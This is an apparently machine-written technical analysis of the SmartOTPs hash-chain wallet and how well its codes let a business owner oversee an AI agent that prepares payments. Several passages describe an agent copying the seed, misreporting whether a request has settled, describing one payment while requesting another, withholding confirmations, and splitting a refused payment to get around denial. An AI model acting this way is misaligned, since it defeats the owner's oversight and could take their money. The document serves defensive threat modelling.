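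The rule counts only the leaves in one subtree because an outsider cannot see the leaves in later subtrees until the owner opens and uses those subtrees. But the client stores the leaves for the whole tree, and Homoliak and colleagues state that subtrees help only if the attacker cannot access the client's storage. An AI agent running on the same computer might well have that access.

Security against such an agent depends on the number of leaves in the whole tree. With 2²⁰ leaves, a 128-bit code gives 128 − 2 − 20 = 106-bit security. Trying all the possibilities would still take more than two million years at the same speed, so reading the client's files would not help the agent guess a code. Full 128-bit security against this agent would require 150-bit codes, or 14 words.

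T/Key also adds a random string for each user, but SmartOTPs' formula for the steps of a chain does not include one. An attacker could therefore compare each guess with the leaves of many owners at once. The rule does not account for this because it covers only a single owner's codes.

Like the proof for T/Key, all these figures assume a perfectly random hash function, known as a random oracle. Cryptographers often assume this because it lets them prove limits on an attacker's chances, but real hash functions only approximate it. The prototype uses SHA-3, shortened to 128 bits. If somebody found a faster way to reverse it than guessing, the codes would be less secure than the rule implies.

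Quantum computers could also make guessing faster. Homoliak's later thesis, *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), keeps the same construction and the same rule for ordinary computers. It estimates that 128-bit security against a quantum computer, with 64 leaves per subtree, would require codes of about 205 bits, or 19 words.

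## Who holds each secret, and which of them could an agent be allowed to hold?

An agent that reads the client's files can see every hash in the Merkle tree and still not work out a code. Other parts of SmartOTPs would be far more useful to it. This is where everything is once the wallet is in normal use:

| Item | Where it is | Secret? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Authenticator, and the owner's written backup | Yes | Somebody copies it |
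| Unused codes | Nowhere, until the authenticator computes one for the owner | Yes | Somebody gets one before the owner has decided to use it |
| Signing key | Signing wallet | Yes | Somebody copies it or signs with it |
| Leaves and other tree hashes | Client | No | Somebody alters them, which blocks payments |
| Root | Wallet contract | No | Somebody replaces it during set-up |
| Public key that matches the signing key | Wallet contract | No | Somebody replaces it during set-up |
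| Address of the wallet contract | Owner's records | No | Somebody gives the owner the wrong one |

Anyone, including an agent, may read the root and the public key, but an agent must not be able to replace them or the stored value in Lamport's scheme. The contract's address matters because an owner with the wrong one would pay into somebody else's contract.

The owner types each code into the client, where an agent may see it. This does little harm, because the owner has already decided to release the request and the code works for no other request. It would be a serious problem if the agent could get the code earlier. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) shows that approval codes do not constrain an agent if they are delivered where it can read them, and that a trusted device outside its reach is necessary but not sufficient. In SmartOTPs that device is the authenticator,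 and the owner can undo its protection by setting it up carelessly.

### Setting up on a trusted computer

By default, Homoliak and colleagues assume that the owner sets up the wallet on a computer that nobody has tampered with:

1. The authenticator generates a random seed and displays it as twelve words. The owner writes them down as a recovery phrase.
2. The signing wallet generates a signing key and the matching public key.
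3. The owner types the seed into the client, or scans it as a QR code.
4. The client computes the starting value of every chain, hashes along each chain to its leaf, and stores the leaves. It then deletes the seed and the starting values.
5. The client computes the root and prepares the transaction that will create the wallet contract. The signing wallet adds the public key.
6. The blockchain creates the contract and gives it an address. The client displays the address and the owner records it.

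This is convenient, because the owner copies only twelve words and an ordinary computer does all the hashing. For a short time, though, the client has the one secret that produces every code. A tampered client could keep the seed instead of deleting it. It could also replace the root or the public key, and the owner would see nothing wrong with the address on the screen.

Copying a seed leaves no trace, because the owner's codes keep working and the contract behaves as before. *Detecting and Preventing Credential Misuse in OTP-Based Two and Half Factor Authentication* adapts SmartOTPs to the problem of stolen and misused secrets, but only for logins.

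An agent could copy the seed if it is already on the computer when the owner types the seed in. An owner may well start using an agent first and only later decide that its payments need approval. If the owner instead sets up the wallet before installing the agent, the agent will not find the seed on the computer unless a copy survives in a backup or a temporary file.

### Setting up on an untrusted computer

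The other procedure keeps the seed inside the authenticator, which does the hashing itself:

1. The owner enters the size of the tree and the length of the chains into both the authenticator and the client.
2. The authenticator generates the seed, computes all the leaves, saves them to a microSD memory card and displays the root.
3. The owner moves the card to the client, which stores the leaves, computes the root from them and prepares the transaction that will create the contract.
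4. The signing wallet displays the root from that transaction, along with the address that the contract will have.
5. The owner compares the root on the signing wallet with the root on the authenticator. If they are the same, the owner presses the button on the signing wallet and records the address from its display.

A tampered client gets no secrets from the card, because the leaves are only hashes. It could still try to create the contract with a different root, but the owner would see different roots on the two displays.

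The address protects the public key. In this procedure the blockchain has to compute the address from the public key and the root:

address = h(public key ‖ root)

The signing wallet has the genuine public key, so it can compute the correct address without relying on the client. If the client replaced the public key, the contract would have a different address from the one in the owner's records, and the owner would not send money there.

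All of this depends on the owner comparing the root carefully. In the prototype, the root is 128 bits long, or 32 hexadecimal characters. Homoliak and colleagues assume that the owner follows every procedure correctly, so an owner who checked only the first four characters before pressing the button would have much weaker protection than they describe.

The procedure also requires much more of the authenticator. For a tree with 2²⁰ chains of 32 codes each, the authenticator has to compute about 36 million hashes before the owner can use the wallet. A chip computing a thousand hashes a second would need about ten hours. The leaves would take up 16.8 MB on the card.

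One of the prototype authenticators consists of a $2 circuit board with an ESP8266 chip, a small screen and a keypad, and costs less than $5 in total. The ESP8266 has built-in Wi-Fi, so the device is air-gapped only while its software leaves the radio off. The other prototype is a smartphone app. A phone that its owner also uses for email is hardly offline, and some agents can operate phones.

The memory card is a small exception to the air gap. Homoliak and colleagues conclude that an attacker could read nothing secret from the card. They do not discuss what a tampered client might write to it, which could matter if the owner later put the card back into the authenticator.

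### When the seed comes out again

When the owner replaces the computer that runs the client, they have to repeat part of the set-up because the new computer needs the leaves. They can move the leaves from the authenticator on a memory card, or type the seed into the new client so that it can recompute them. They have the same choice if a disk fails or if a person or an agent deletes the files.

It arises again when the codes run out and the owner needs a new tree. In the version for a trusted computer, the authenticator displays the seed and the owner copies it into the client, as during the initial setup. In the version for an untrusted computer, the owner transfers the new tree's leaves by memory card, then checks that the authenticator and the signing wallet display the same two values: the new root, and a hash of that root and the old tree's last code.

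Most owners will replace their laptop more often than they make a new tree. The owner of the steel firm might set everything up on a clean computer, install an agent a year later, and replace the laptop two years after that. If the agent is already running on the new laptop when the owner types in the seed, the original clean setup no longer protects the seed.

Replacing the tree doesn't help if someone has copied the seed. The authenticator derives the new tree's higher-numbered starting values from the same seed, so that person can compute the new codes too. To shut them out, the owner would have to generate a new seed, create a new wallet contract and move the money there.

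In the prototype, the seed looks exactly like a code because both are twelve words from the same list. An owner who has already typed the seed into the client when prompted may not be suspicious if the client prompts for it again. With the memory-card procedure, the client never has a legitimate need for the seed.

### Losing a device

The recovery phrase is the seed written as words. If the authenticator breaks or goes missing, the owner enters the phrase into a new one, which then produces the same codes. The contract doesn't need to change.

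The phrase therefore needs as much protection as the authenticator. Writing it on paper and keeping it in a safe protects it from agents as well as anything can. A photograph of it in an online photo library, or a copy in a notes app, would give the seed to any agent with access to the owner's files. If somebody stole the authenticator, a new device restored from the phrase would produce the same codes as the stolen one, so the thief would need only the signing key to take the money.

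Signing wallets usually have their own recovery phrase. An owner who lost the signing wallet and had no backup could still compute codes but couldn't make requests, because the prototype contract has no built-in operation for replacing the public key.

Banks can help a customer who has lost all their credentials. *Cryptocurrencies with security policies and two factor authentication* (2022) points out that blockchains have no such fallback, and proposes a contract that holds the user's funds and requires a second factor in exceptional cases, such as a very large payment or a request to recover a key. In Homoliak and colleagues' design, the owner instead gives the contract a last-resort address and a timeout. If the timeout passes without any activity, anyone can call a function that sends all the money to that address and destroys the contract.

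Three rules protect this function from abuse:

- Changing the address or the timeout requires a signature and a code, just like a payment.
- The last-resort address must differ from the owner's ordinary one, because an attacker might control that one by the time the owner has lost everything.
- Only a confirmed request counts as activity. A thief who had the signing key but no codes couldn't keep the money locked up by signing new requests.

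The timeout is a compromise, because a 30-day limit could empty the firm's wallet into the last-resort address during a long illness, while a two-year limit would make an owner who had lost both devices wait two years for the money.

This is also the only way to move money out of the contract without a code, so the key to the last-resort address is another secret to keep from the agent. An agent with that key could take everything if the owner confirmed nothing for the whole timeout. If it also ran the client, it could make this more likely by withholding the owner's confirmations, although the owner would probably notice when unpaid suppliers complained.

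### One attacker at a time

Homoliak and colleagues analyse what three attackers could do. One has the signing key, another tampers with the client, and the third has the authenticator. Each wants to move the owner's money or make the wallet unusable. All three can watch the network and get their own transactions processed ahead of the owner's, but they can't take over the blockchain or break the hash function.

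An attacker who has the signing key can make requests but can't confirm them, even with codes the owner has already used. This holds only if the owner waits until a request has settled on the blockchain before giving its code. The attacker can use up codes by flooding the contract with requests, but can't open the next subtree or introduce a different tree, because both steps need a code from the owner.

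An attacker who controls the client can't make a request alone, because the signing key never leaves the signing wallet, but they can change the details of a payment on its way there. Homoliak and colleagues therefore require a signing wallet with its own display, which the owner has to read before pressing the button. If the wallet were a program on the same computer as the client, the attacker could make both show the right payment while the owner signed a different one.

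The code does not protect against this attacker, because an owner who has signed a false payment without noticing will go on to confirm it with a genuine code from the authenticator. A tampered client can also do nothing, which delays payments until the owner switches to another computer.

An attacker who has only the authenticator can compute every code but has no requests to use them on, because making a request requires the signing key. Opening the next subtree needs no signature, so this attacker could do it, but only when the owner would have to open it anyway.

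The paper presents its main results about the signing key and the client as theorems, but supports them with short written justifications, not formal proofs. Homoliak and colleagues also ran three automated tools on the prototype contract and found no vulnerabilities. Such tools mainly detect known kinds of programming error and could easily miss a design rule that the contract fails to enforce.

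The biggest limitation is that the analysis covers only one attacker at a time. The paper calls the three attackers "exclusively occurring", and *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* repeats the assumption. This is reasonable for ordinary theft, since a burglar who takes a device from a drawer is unlikely to also control the owner's laptop, but much less so for an agent, which works on the laptop every day and may get more access over time because that saves the owner work.

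### What an agent could safely have

The results can be read as a guide to how much an agent could hold before the protection fails:

| What the agent has | Does the analysis cover it? | What still protects the money |
|---|---|---|
| Tree hashes and root | Yes | The signing key and the codes |
| Control of the client | Yes | The signing wallet's display, if the owner reads it |
| Signing key | Yes | The codes |
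| Seed or authenticator | Yes | The signing key |
| Control of the client, and the seed | No | The signing wallet's display, with no second chance |
| Control of the client, and the signing key | No | The owner's refusal to confirm a request they cannot check |
| Signing key and seed | No | Nothing |

An agent that prepares payments will normally have full or nearly full control of the client. The owner should therefore expect the protection to come from the signing wallet, which shows the £40,000 and the account number on a screen that the agent can't alter. The code gives the owner a second chance to stop a payment. In the earlier example, the owner signed request 17, then noticed the wrong account number and didn't confirm the request. If the agent had copied the seed during set-up, it could have supplied code 17 itself, and the owner could not have stopped the payment after signing.

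If the agent also held the signing key, it would sign its own requests, and the owner would only have to type in twelve words for each payment. This might seem safe because it resembles the case of the stolen key, in which the attacker can request payments but not confirm them.

The resemblance is misleading because an owner whose key has been stolen still makes their own requests and has no reason to confirm anyone else's. Here every request comes from the agent, and the owner is supposed to confirm most of them. The authenticator displays only a code, so the owner has to find out elsewhere what request 17 is. If they look it up on a client that the agent controls, the agent has written both the request and its description, so it could request one payment and show the owner another.

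Neither result in the paper covers an agent that has both the key and the client, because such an agent removes the protections that each result relies on. The codes protect against a stolen key because the owner knows which requests are their own and learns the request numbers from an honest client. The display protects against a tampered client because only the device with the display can sign.

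The result for a stolen key would be more relevant if the owner read each request on a computer that the agent couldn't access. The owner could do this in principle, because the contract stores the details of every request publicly. But it would add a step to every payment, and the owner gave the agent the key to save a step.

An owner could also end up with this arrangement by accident. If they used a wallet program on the laptop instead of a separate signing wallet, an agent with full control of that laptop could reach both the signing key and the client.

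## Does each code approve exactly one action that the person has seen?

Even if the owner of the steel firm has kept both the seed and the signing key away from the agent, three things could still go wrong when the owner types in code 17. The code might work a second time, so that the supplier gets £80,000. It might work for another request, so that the money goes to somebody else. Or it might release request 17 only once, but request 17 might not be what the owner thinks it is.

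The wallet contract can prevent the first two by calculation and record-keeping, but it can't check what the owner knows.

### Recording the request before revealing the code

If the owner sent the payment details and a one-time code in one message, someone who intercepted it could keep the code and replace the details. A signature doesn't have this weakness, because it is valid only for the message the owner signed. It is also better evidence in a dispute, because it shows that the holder of the key agreed to pay £40,000 to a particular account, whereas a code shows only that somebody had the authenticator.

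Homoliak and colleagues therefore have the contract fix the details of the payment before the owner reveals a code. They call this a two-stage protocol. With an agent preparing the payment, it works like this:

1. The agent enters the type of operation, the payee's address and the amount into the client, which passes them to the signing wallet.
2. The signing wallet displays the details. The owner reads them and presses the button, and the wallet signs the request.
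3. The contract checks the signature, adds the request to a list under the next free number, and marks it as pending. The client learns the number from the contract and shows it to the owner.
4. Once the request has settled on the blockchain, the owner keys the number into the authenticator and copies the code into the client.
5. The client sends the contract the number, the code and the membership proof. The contract checks that request 17 is still pending and that the code is the right one for 17. It then makes the payment it recorded in step 3 and removes the pending mark.

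The message in step 5 contains no payee or amount, so an interceptor has nothing useful to change. The contract doesn't check who sent the message, but anyone who copies code 17 on its way can use it only to pay the steel supplier £40,000, as the owner wanted.

The request number plays the same role as the message in a digital signature. Code 17 works only for number 17 because the code has a fixed place in the tree. Number 17 refers to only one payment because the contract can add requests to its list but can't replace the details of an old one. Hashing secures the link between the code and the number, but the link between the number and the payment is only as reliable as the contract's list.

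Homoliak and colleagues suggest restarting the operation count at each new layer, because the numbers get long in a large tree. With 1,024 chains in a subtree, the owner would never have to type a number above 1,024. But every layer would then have a request 17, so the authenticator would need some other way to know which layer the contract had reached. They don't explain how it would find out.

### Submitting a code twice

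Submitting a captured code again is called a replay. In SmartOTPs, the pending mark prevents this. After the contract has paid the supplier, request 17 is no longer pending, so the contract rejects a second submission before checking the code.

In the paper's pseudocode, though, the contract makes the payment before it removes the mark. The recipient of an Ethereum payment can be another program, which may start running as soon as the money arrives, so programmers usually update their own records before paying. Homoliak and colleagues checked the prototype with automated tools that look for this kind of error and found none, so the prototype probably handles the payment safely. A contract rebuilt from the pseudocode alone might not.

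A code can also be reused if its payment fails. Suppose the wallet holds the equivalent of £30,000, too little to cover request 17, when the owner confirms that request. The contract won't pay out more than it holds, so the confirmation fails. A failed transaction on Ethereum leaves a contract's records unchanged, so the request stays pending, but the code is now public. Once the firm tops up the wallet, anybody could submit code 17 again, and the payment would go through.

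The contract would still make only the one payment the owner approved. But an owner who assumed that payment had failed for good might already have paid the supplier from the firm's bank account. An agent instructed to handle failed payments could resubmit the code without anyone intending harm. The paper includes no operation for withdrawing a request, so request 17 would stay open until the contract cancelled its layer.

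### When the blockchain splits

A contract can refuse a used code only if its list stays intact. If a company checked codes on its own server and restored it from an old backup, request 17 might become pending again, and code 17 would then work again. Lamport faced a similar problem when a crash made the computer ask for an old password. Homoliak and colleagues point out that a check by a central party is only as secure as that party. On a blockchain, no single computer can change the list.

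However, the computers that maintain a blockchain can briefly hold different versions of its recent history, because two of them may add different blocks of transactions at almost the same moment. The network then keeps one version and drops the other. Transactions that appeared only in the dropped version have to be added again, and their order may change.

This matters because the contract numbers requests in the order they arrive. Suppose a thief has stolen the signing key and submits a request at about the same time as the owner. In one version of the blockchain, the owner's request to pay £40,000 for steel arrives first and becomes number 17. In the other, the thief's request does. If the owner sees the first version and reveals code 17, but the network then settles on the second, the code can release the thief's payment because nothing in the code distinguishes the two requests. A signature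 on the steel payment could not have released the thief's payment.

In 2020, Homoliak and colleagues advised waiting until the network had added 12 blocks, which took about three minutes on Ethereum. The client can count the blocks in the background and resubmit the request if it disappears in a split. Some other blockchains, such as Algorand, settle so quickly that the problem doesn't arise.

Ethereum has since moved to a system in which participants called validators lock up some of its currency as a stake and vote on which blocks to accept. Abraham, Buterin and Zanolini explain in *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025) that a block becomes final after two rounds of voting. Edgington, who writes about Ethereum's voting system, notes that this takes votes representing at least two-thirds of the stake. Reversing a final block would be extremely expensive because, according to the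 Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*, the network can penalise at least a third of the stake if two conflicting blocks both become final.

Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds and groups the slots into periods of 32. The votes take two periods, or 12.8 minutes, and the Ethereum Foundation adds 3.2 minutes for the average wait until the next period begins, for a total of 16 minutes. Twelve blocks now take about 2.4 minutes, so the wait advised in 2020 is much too short for a block to become final.

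| What the owner waits for | Time on Ethereum today | What the assurance rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks | About 2.4 minutes | A split rarely lasts that long |
| Fast confirmation | About 13 seconds | Validators' messages arrive on time, and any attacker is not too powerful |
| Finality | 13 to 19 minutes | Heavy losses for validators if conflicting blocks become final |

Edgington warns that fast confirmation doesn't tolerate network delays and isn't backed by financial penalties. When the network has problems, it falls back to finality, and the wait is over 13 minutes again. Thirteen seconds may be good enough for everyday purchases, but an owner releasing £40,000 loses little by waiting a quarter of an hour for finality. *Single slot finality*, a page on Ethereum's website, describes a plan to make each block final within its own slot, which would almost remove the wait.

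The client waits for each request to settle, so an agent that controls the client could tell the owner that a request had settled before it had. This is dangerous mainly if the agent also has the signing key. Homoliak and colleagues do not analyze that combination.

An owner with a dozen invoices can sign all the requests, do something else until the requests are final, and then enter the codes, so they wait only once. By then, they need a reliable way to tell which number belongs to which invoice.

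### No trusted screen shows both the payment and its number

The authenticator can't show the owner what a code approves. When the owner keys in 17, the device computes and displays the code for that request, but it never receives the payee or the amount. Its screen would look the same whether request 17 were for £4 or £400,000. To show the details, it would need somebody to type or scan them in every time, and even then it couldn't check whether they matched the contract's list.

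The signing wallet does show the payment, but only before the contract has given it a number. The two pieces of information therefore appear together only on the client:

| Screen | Payee and amount | Operation number | Could an agent on the laptop alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing wallet | Yes, before the owner signs | No, because the request doesn't have one yet | No |
| Client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
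| Authenticator | No | Yes, after the owner types it | No |

This is often harmless. If the owner intends to pay every invoice they have signed, confirming request 16 instead of request 17 only changes the order of the payments.

It does matter when the owner has changed their mind about a request. In the earlier case, the owner signed a payment with the wrong account number and then decided not to confirm it. If the client showed that request's number beside the description of a different invoice, the owner would fetch the code for the payment they meant to refuse. The result that Homoliak and colleagues give for a tampered client is that the owner can prevent any malicious request from being made. It doesn't cover this case, because the owner has already signed the request.

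A number that is too high causes a different problem. If the owner mistypes 17 as 71, the authenticator displays code 71. The contract rejects that code for request 17, but the client now has it. When the owner signs request 71, somebody with access to the client could confirm it without asking the owner. A much higher number could be worse because, as in S/KEY, a later code reveals the earlier ones in its chain.

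An owner who keeps a list of the request numbers on paper has some protection, because the numbers rise by one with each signed request, so 1,041 would look odd straight after 16. The owner could also look up request 17 in the contract's public records, using a phone that the agent can't control. The protocol includes neither precaution and has the owner take the number from the client.

### How much the signing wallet shows

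The owner therefore learns about a payment mainly from the signing wallet. Checking the wallet's display works well in SmartOTPs because the owner typed in the details and already knows what they meant to pay.

When an agent has filled in the details, the owner has nothing of their own to compare them with. Comparing the signing wallet's screen with the client's shows only that the two match, which they would even if the account number were false. The owner needs a source that the agent hasn't written, such as a signed contract or the bank details on an old paper invoice.

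The display also has to show the whole payment. Homoliak and colleagues found that neither of the signing wallets they used did this when the owner signed a call to a contract. The Trezor One displayed only the first 24 bytes of the data, and the Trezor T only the first 35.

What this leaves out depends on how Ethereum arranges the data. With the fields in the order that the paper's pseudocode gives, a request looks like this:

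```
bytes 1-4      which function the contract should run
bytes 5-16     zeros, to fill up the space
bytes 17-36    the payee's address
bytes 37-68    the amount
bytes 69-100   the type of operation
```

The Trezor One would show eight of the address's 20 bytes, and the Trezor T would show 19. Neither would show the amount. An attacker who had tampered with the client could therefore change the amount and the hidden bytes of the address without changing what the device showed.

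Homoliak and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer. In their own contract, they put the address first because it is the most important thing for the owner to check. Even eight bytes allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, so making a second address that looks the same on the smaller screen would take enormous effort. If the amount were changed, the payment would still go to the right supplier, who could return the excess.

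The type of operation is more worrying, because it determines what the contract does with the address. The owner can use the contract to pay an address or to set it as the last-resort address, which receives everything if the wallet is inactive for too long. If the contract followed the pseudocode, both requests could look identical on these two devices. The argument that a tampered client can't deceive a careful owner assumes that the device shows the details of what the owner signs, which the prototype's devices didn't fully do.

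These findings date from 2020 and apply to two models with the software they had then. What a signing wallet shows today depends on its model, its software and whether it recognises the contract. If it can't interpret a request, it may show only raw data or a hash, and approving such a request is called blind signing. SmartOTPs uses its own contract, and there is no particular reason to expect a commercial device to recognise it. An owner could check by preparing a small test payment and seeing whether the device shows the payee, the amount and the type of operation in full.

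Even several experienced people signing together can approve the wrong thing when a great deal is at stake. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its own signers gave valid signatures to a transaction they mistook for a routine transfer. Bybit wasn't using one-time codes, and we can't tell from one theft how often such mistakes happen.

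A code from the authenticator might not correct such a mistake. An owner who misunderstood the request when signing it will probably still misunderstand it 15 minutes later, and the authenticator gives them no new information. The second step helps if the owner uses the wait to recheck the account number or call the supplier. It would also help if a second person held the authenticator and looked up the request independently.

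### The European rule on payment codes

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that a one-time code that doesn't name its action is not a full second factor for an agent. European law already has a similar rule for online payments. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a payment provider must link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and a specific payee, which is called dynamic linking.

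The details are in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. The rule applies to payment service providers such as banks. It was not written for a contract that holds its owner's money, but it gives a useful standard for comparison:

| What Article 5 requires | What SmartOTPs does |
|---|---|
| The payer is aware of the amount and the payee | The signing wallet shows them, as far as its display allows |
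| The code is specific to that amount and payee | The code is specific to a number, and the contract stores the amount and payee under that number |
| The code that the provider accepts matches what the payer agreed to | The contract pays only what it recorded from the signed request |
| Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid | A changed request needs a new signature and gets a new number, so the old code fails, except possibly after a split in the blockchain |
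| The information on display stays genuine while the payer generates and uses the code | At that stage, only the client shows the payment, and an agent may control the client |

SmartOTPs comes close to meeting the middle three requirements, though indirectly. Its signature is linked to the payment as Article 5 describes, but its one-time code is linked to the payment only through the contract's list.

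The last requirement is harder to meet. Article 5 requires providers to protect the amount, the payee and whatever the payer sees throughout the process, including "the generation, transmission and use of the authentication code". In SmartOTPs, the owner sees a trustworthy display of the payment only at the start. When they generate the code, perhaps 16 minutes later, the authenticator shows them a number and twelve words.

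The European rule is looser in that it lets a payer approve a batch of payments with a single code, as long as the code is specific to the total amount and to the payees. If an owner approved twelve invoices this way, the code wouldn't have to fix how much each supplier received, so an agent could in principle get the total right and the individual amounts wrong. SmartOTPs requires a signature and a code for every payment, which means more typing but avoids this problem.

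The EU is preparing to replace these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The regulation was not yet law in early November because the European Parliament had not held its second reading.

The text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps strong customer authentication, the stricter identity check that Article 5 is part of, and gives it its own article. It also requires the payer's provider to screen each payment for signs of fraud before carrying it out, and allows the provider to use the customer's payment history and the payee's account identifier to do so. A bank could therefore notice that a familiar supplier's invoice gave an unfamiliar account number, even if the owner had approved the payment. A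 SmartOTPs contract does no such screening and pays once the signature and code are correct.

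## How many approvals can the codes support before they run out?

The number of codes equals the number of hash chains times the number of codes in each chain. The large example tree from Homoliak and colleagues has 1,024 subtrees, each with 1,024 chains of 32 codes. That makes 32,768 codes per subtree and about 33.5 million in all.

The contract reserves the last code in each subtree, which leaves 32,767 for payments and other requests. T/Key's codes expire within a couple of years even if nobody uses them, but these codes stay available until the contract assigns their numbers to requests.

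### Longer chains or more storage

An owner who wants more codes can have more chains, which take up space on the client, or longer ones, which mean more hashing. This is how the options compare with 16-byte hashes:

| Chains | Codes per chain | Total codes | Whole tree on the client | Extra hashes for the contract, average per code | Set-up at 1,000 hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 1 | About 1 million | 33.6 MB | 0 | 52 minutes |
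| 2²⁰ | 32 | About 33.5 million | 33.6 MB | About 16 | 10 hours |
| 2²⁰ | 4,096 | About 4.3 billion (2³²) | 33.6 MB | About 2,000 | 50 days |
| 2³² | 1 | About 4.3 billion (2³²) | 137.4 GB | 0 | 149 days |

A client that stored only the leaves would support the same number of codes in half the space.

The set-up times apply when the authenticator does the hashing, as it does if the owner doesn't trust the computer. Fifty days is too long to wait, so an owner who wanted four billion codes would need a faster authenticator or have to type the seed into the client. A computer doing a million hashes a second would finish in about 72 minutes.

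According to Homoliak and colleagues, longer chains add very little to the average fee for a payment, but they make fees vary more because the contract does more hashing for later codes.

A million codes may not be enough for every user, since several Ethereum contracts had each handled more than a million transactions by 2020.

### What uses up a code

Every signed request uses up a number, even if the owner then refuses to confirm it. Changing the daily spending limit also uses one, as does signing a payment again because the first request lapsed.

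An owner can refuse a payment without losing a code by not pressing the button on the signing wallet, because the contract then never receives the request. If the owner signs everything first and checks it later, or if the agent holds the signing key, every request uses a code. An agent that submits 100 requests a day then uses 100 codes a day, even if the owner confirms only five requests.

Refusing a request may also lead to more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to act after a person denies permission. An agent that couldn't get approval for a £40,000 payment might request two payments of £20,000 instead, which would use two more numbers if the owner signed them.

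The table shows how long the codes last at different rates:

| Signed requests | One subtree (32,768 codes) | Whole tree (about 33.5 million codes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | About 4.5 years | About 4,600 years |
| 100 a day | About 328 days | About 919 years |
| 1 a second | About 9 hours | About 388 days |

Some agents already ask for approval about 100 times a day. Claude Code can ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of security decisions daily, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One request a second is far more than anyone could approve, and would probably mean that an agent with the signing key had gone wrong or that a thief was using up the codes on purpose.

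A layer of 1,024 numbers runs out much sooner than a subtree, and when it does, any requests still waiting in it lapse. At 100 requests a day, this happens about every ten days. If an agent with the signing key kept submitting requests at that rate during the owner's two-week holiday, some would lapse before the owner returned.

At one request a second, a layer lasts 17 minutes. A request on Ethereum takes 16 minutes on average to become final, so most requests would expire before an owner who waits for finality could confirm them.

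### When a subtree or the whole tree runs out

At 100 requests a day, the owner uses up a subtree about every eleven months. Opening the next one takes a single code but cancels all requests still waiting.

The owner chooses when this happens. Once only the reserved code is left, the contract stops accepting ordinary requests. Requests already in the last layer stay open until the owner opens the next subtree, so the owner can first confirm the payments they want to make.

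Homoliak and colleagues estimated the fees for this example at Ethereum's prices in May 2020. Creating the contract cost $6.90, opening a subtree $1.23 and making a transfer $0.20. Prices have changed since then, but opening a subtree costs about as much as six transfers and happens once every 32,768 requests. They expected only large businesses to have to open new subtrees, but a small firm whose agent submitted 100 requests a day would have to as well.

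Replacing the whole tree is more complicated, because the contract has nothing to check a new root against. An ordinary request wouldn't be safe, because a thief with the signing key could take the last number before the owner does and use it to submit a false root. The owner would then have no number left for the genuine root, and the money would be stuck.

SmartOTPs therefore uses a three-step procedure:

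1. The client hashes the new root together with the old tree's last code and sends the result to the contract, which adds it to a list.
2. The client sends the new root, and the contract adds it to a second list.
3. The client sends the last code and its membership proof. The contract checks the code, then looks for the first root in the second list that matches an entry in the first list when hashed with the code. That root replaces the old one.

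The first two steps need a signature, so a thief with the signing key can also add entries to the lists. But making a matching pair requires the last code, which the owner reveals only in step 3. Any pair the thief adds after that comes later in the lists, so the contract selects the owner's root.

This argument has a gap. The thief could add so many entries that searching them would take more work than Ethereum allows in one transaction. To prevent this, the contract in the paper's pseudocode clears both lists if either gets too long, but only after the owner has revealed the code. Homoliak and colleagues rely on the owner's entries being first in the lists, and they don't explain what protects the owner if the contract has deleted those entries.

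### Flooding the contract

A thief who has the signing key but no codes can still use up the owner's codes by flooding the contract with requests. At one request a second, using up all 33.5 million codes would take more than a year.

Subtrees limit the damage further. The thief can't open the next subtree, so they can use up at most 32,767 codes before having to wait for the owner.

Flooding also costs money, because Ethereum charges a fee for every request, about 7 cents at the prices in the paper. Using up a whole subtree would therefore cost about $2,400. The fees come out of the account that the signing key controls, so the thief could start by spending the owner's balance.

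The thief can still cause a lot of disruption by sending one request a second. Each of the owner's own requests then lapses within 17 minutes, and the subtree runs out in nine hours. If the owner opens another subtree, the thief can flood that one too.

To end this, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet contract with a new signing key, which takes one confirmed transfer, because the prototype can't replace the old key. If the owner's request gets a number in the subtree's last layer, the thief can't make it lapse, since the contract won't go past that layer until the owner opens the next subtree. The owner can then wait for the request to become final before confirming it.

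An agent with the signing key could cause the same trouble by accident, for example by getting stuck in a loop that resubmits a failed payment. No money would leave the wallet without the owner's codes, but genuine payments could be late.

### How many requests a person can handle

The owner would run out of time to approve actions long before using up the codes. Homoliak and colleagues counted 33 actions in one transfer, including every click, button press, form field and QR scan. An agent could fill in the form, but the owner would still have to read the details, press the button on the signing wallet, enter the number and copy the code.

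Typing the code takes about 14 seconds at the average speed Homoliak and colleagues use, which comes from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), a study of 168,000 volunteers. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* reports that most people typed 30 to 60 words a minute, so a code would take them 12 to 24 seconds.

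Typing twelve words takes longer on a phone. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 36.2 words a minute among 37,370 volunteers, or about 20 seconds for twelve words. The volunteers left mistakes in about 2.3% of the text, but a code has to be exactly right. Copying twelve unrelated words from a small screen would probably take longer than copying the ordinary sentences in these studies. Scanning a QR code would avoid the typing if the client had a camera.

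The owner also needs time to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file that had an ordinary name and contained the raw invoice data.

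| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

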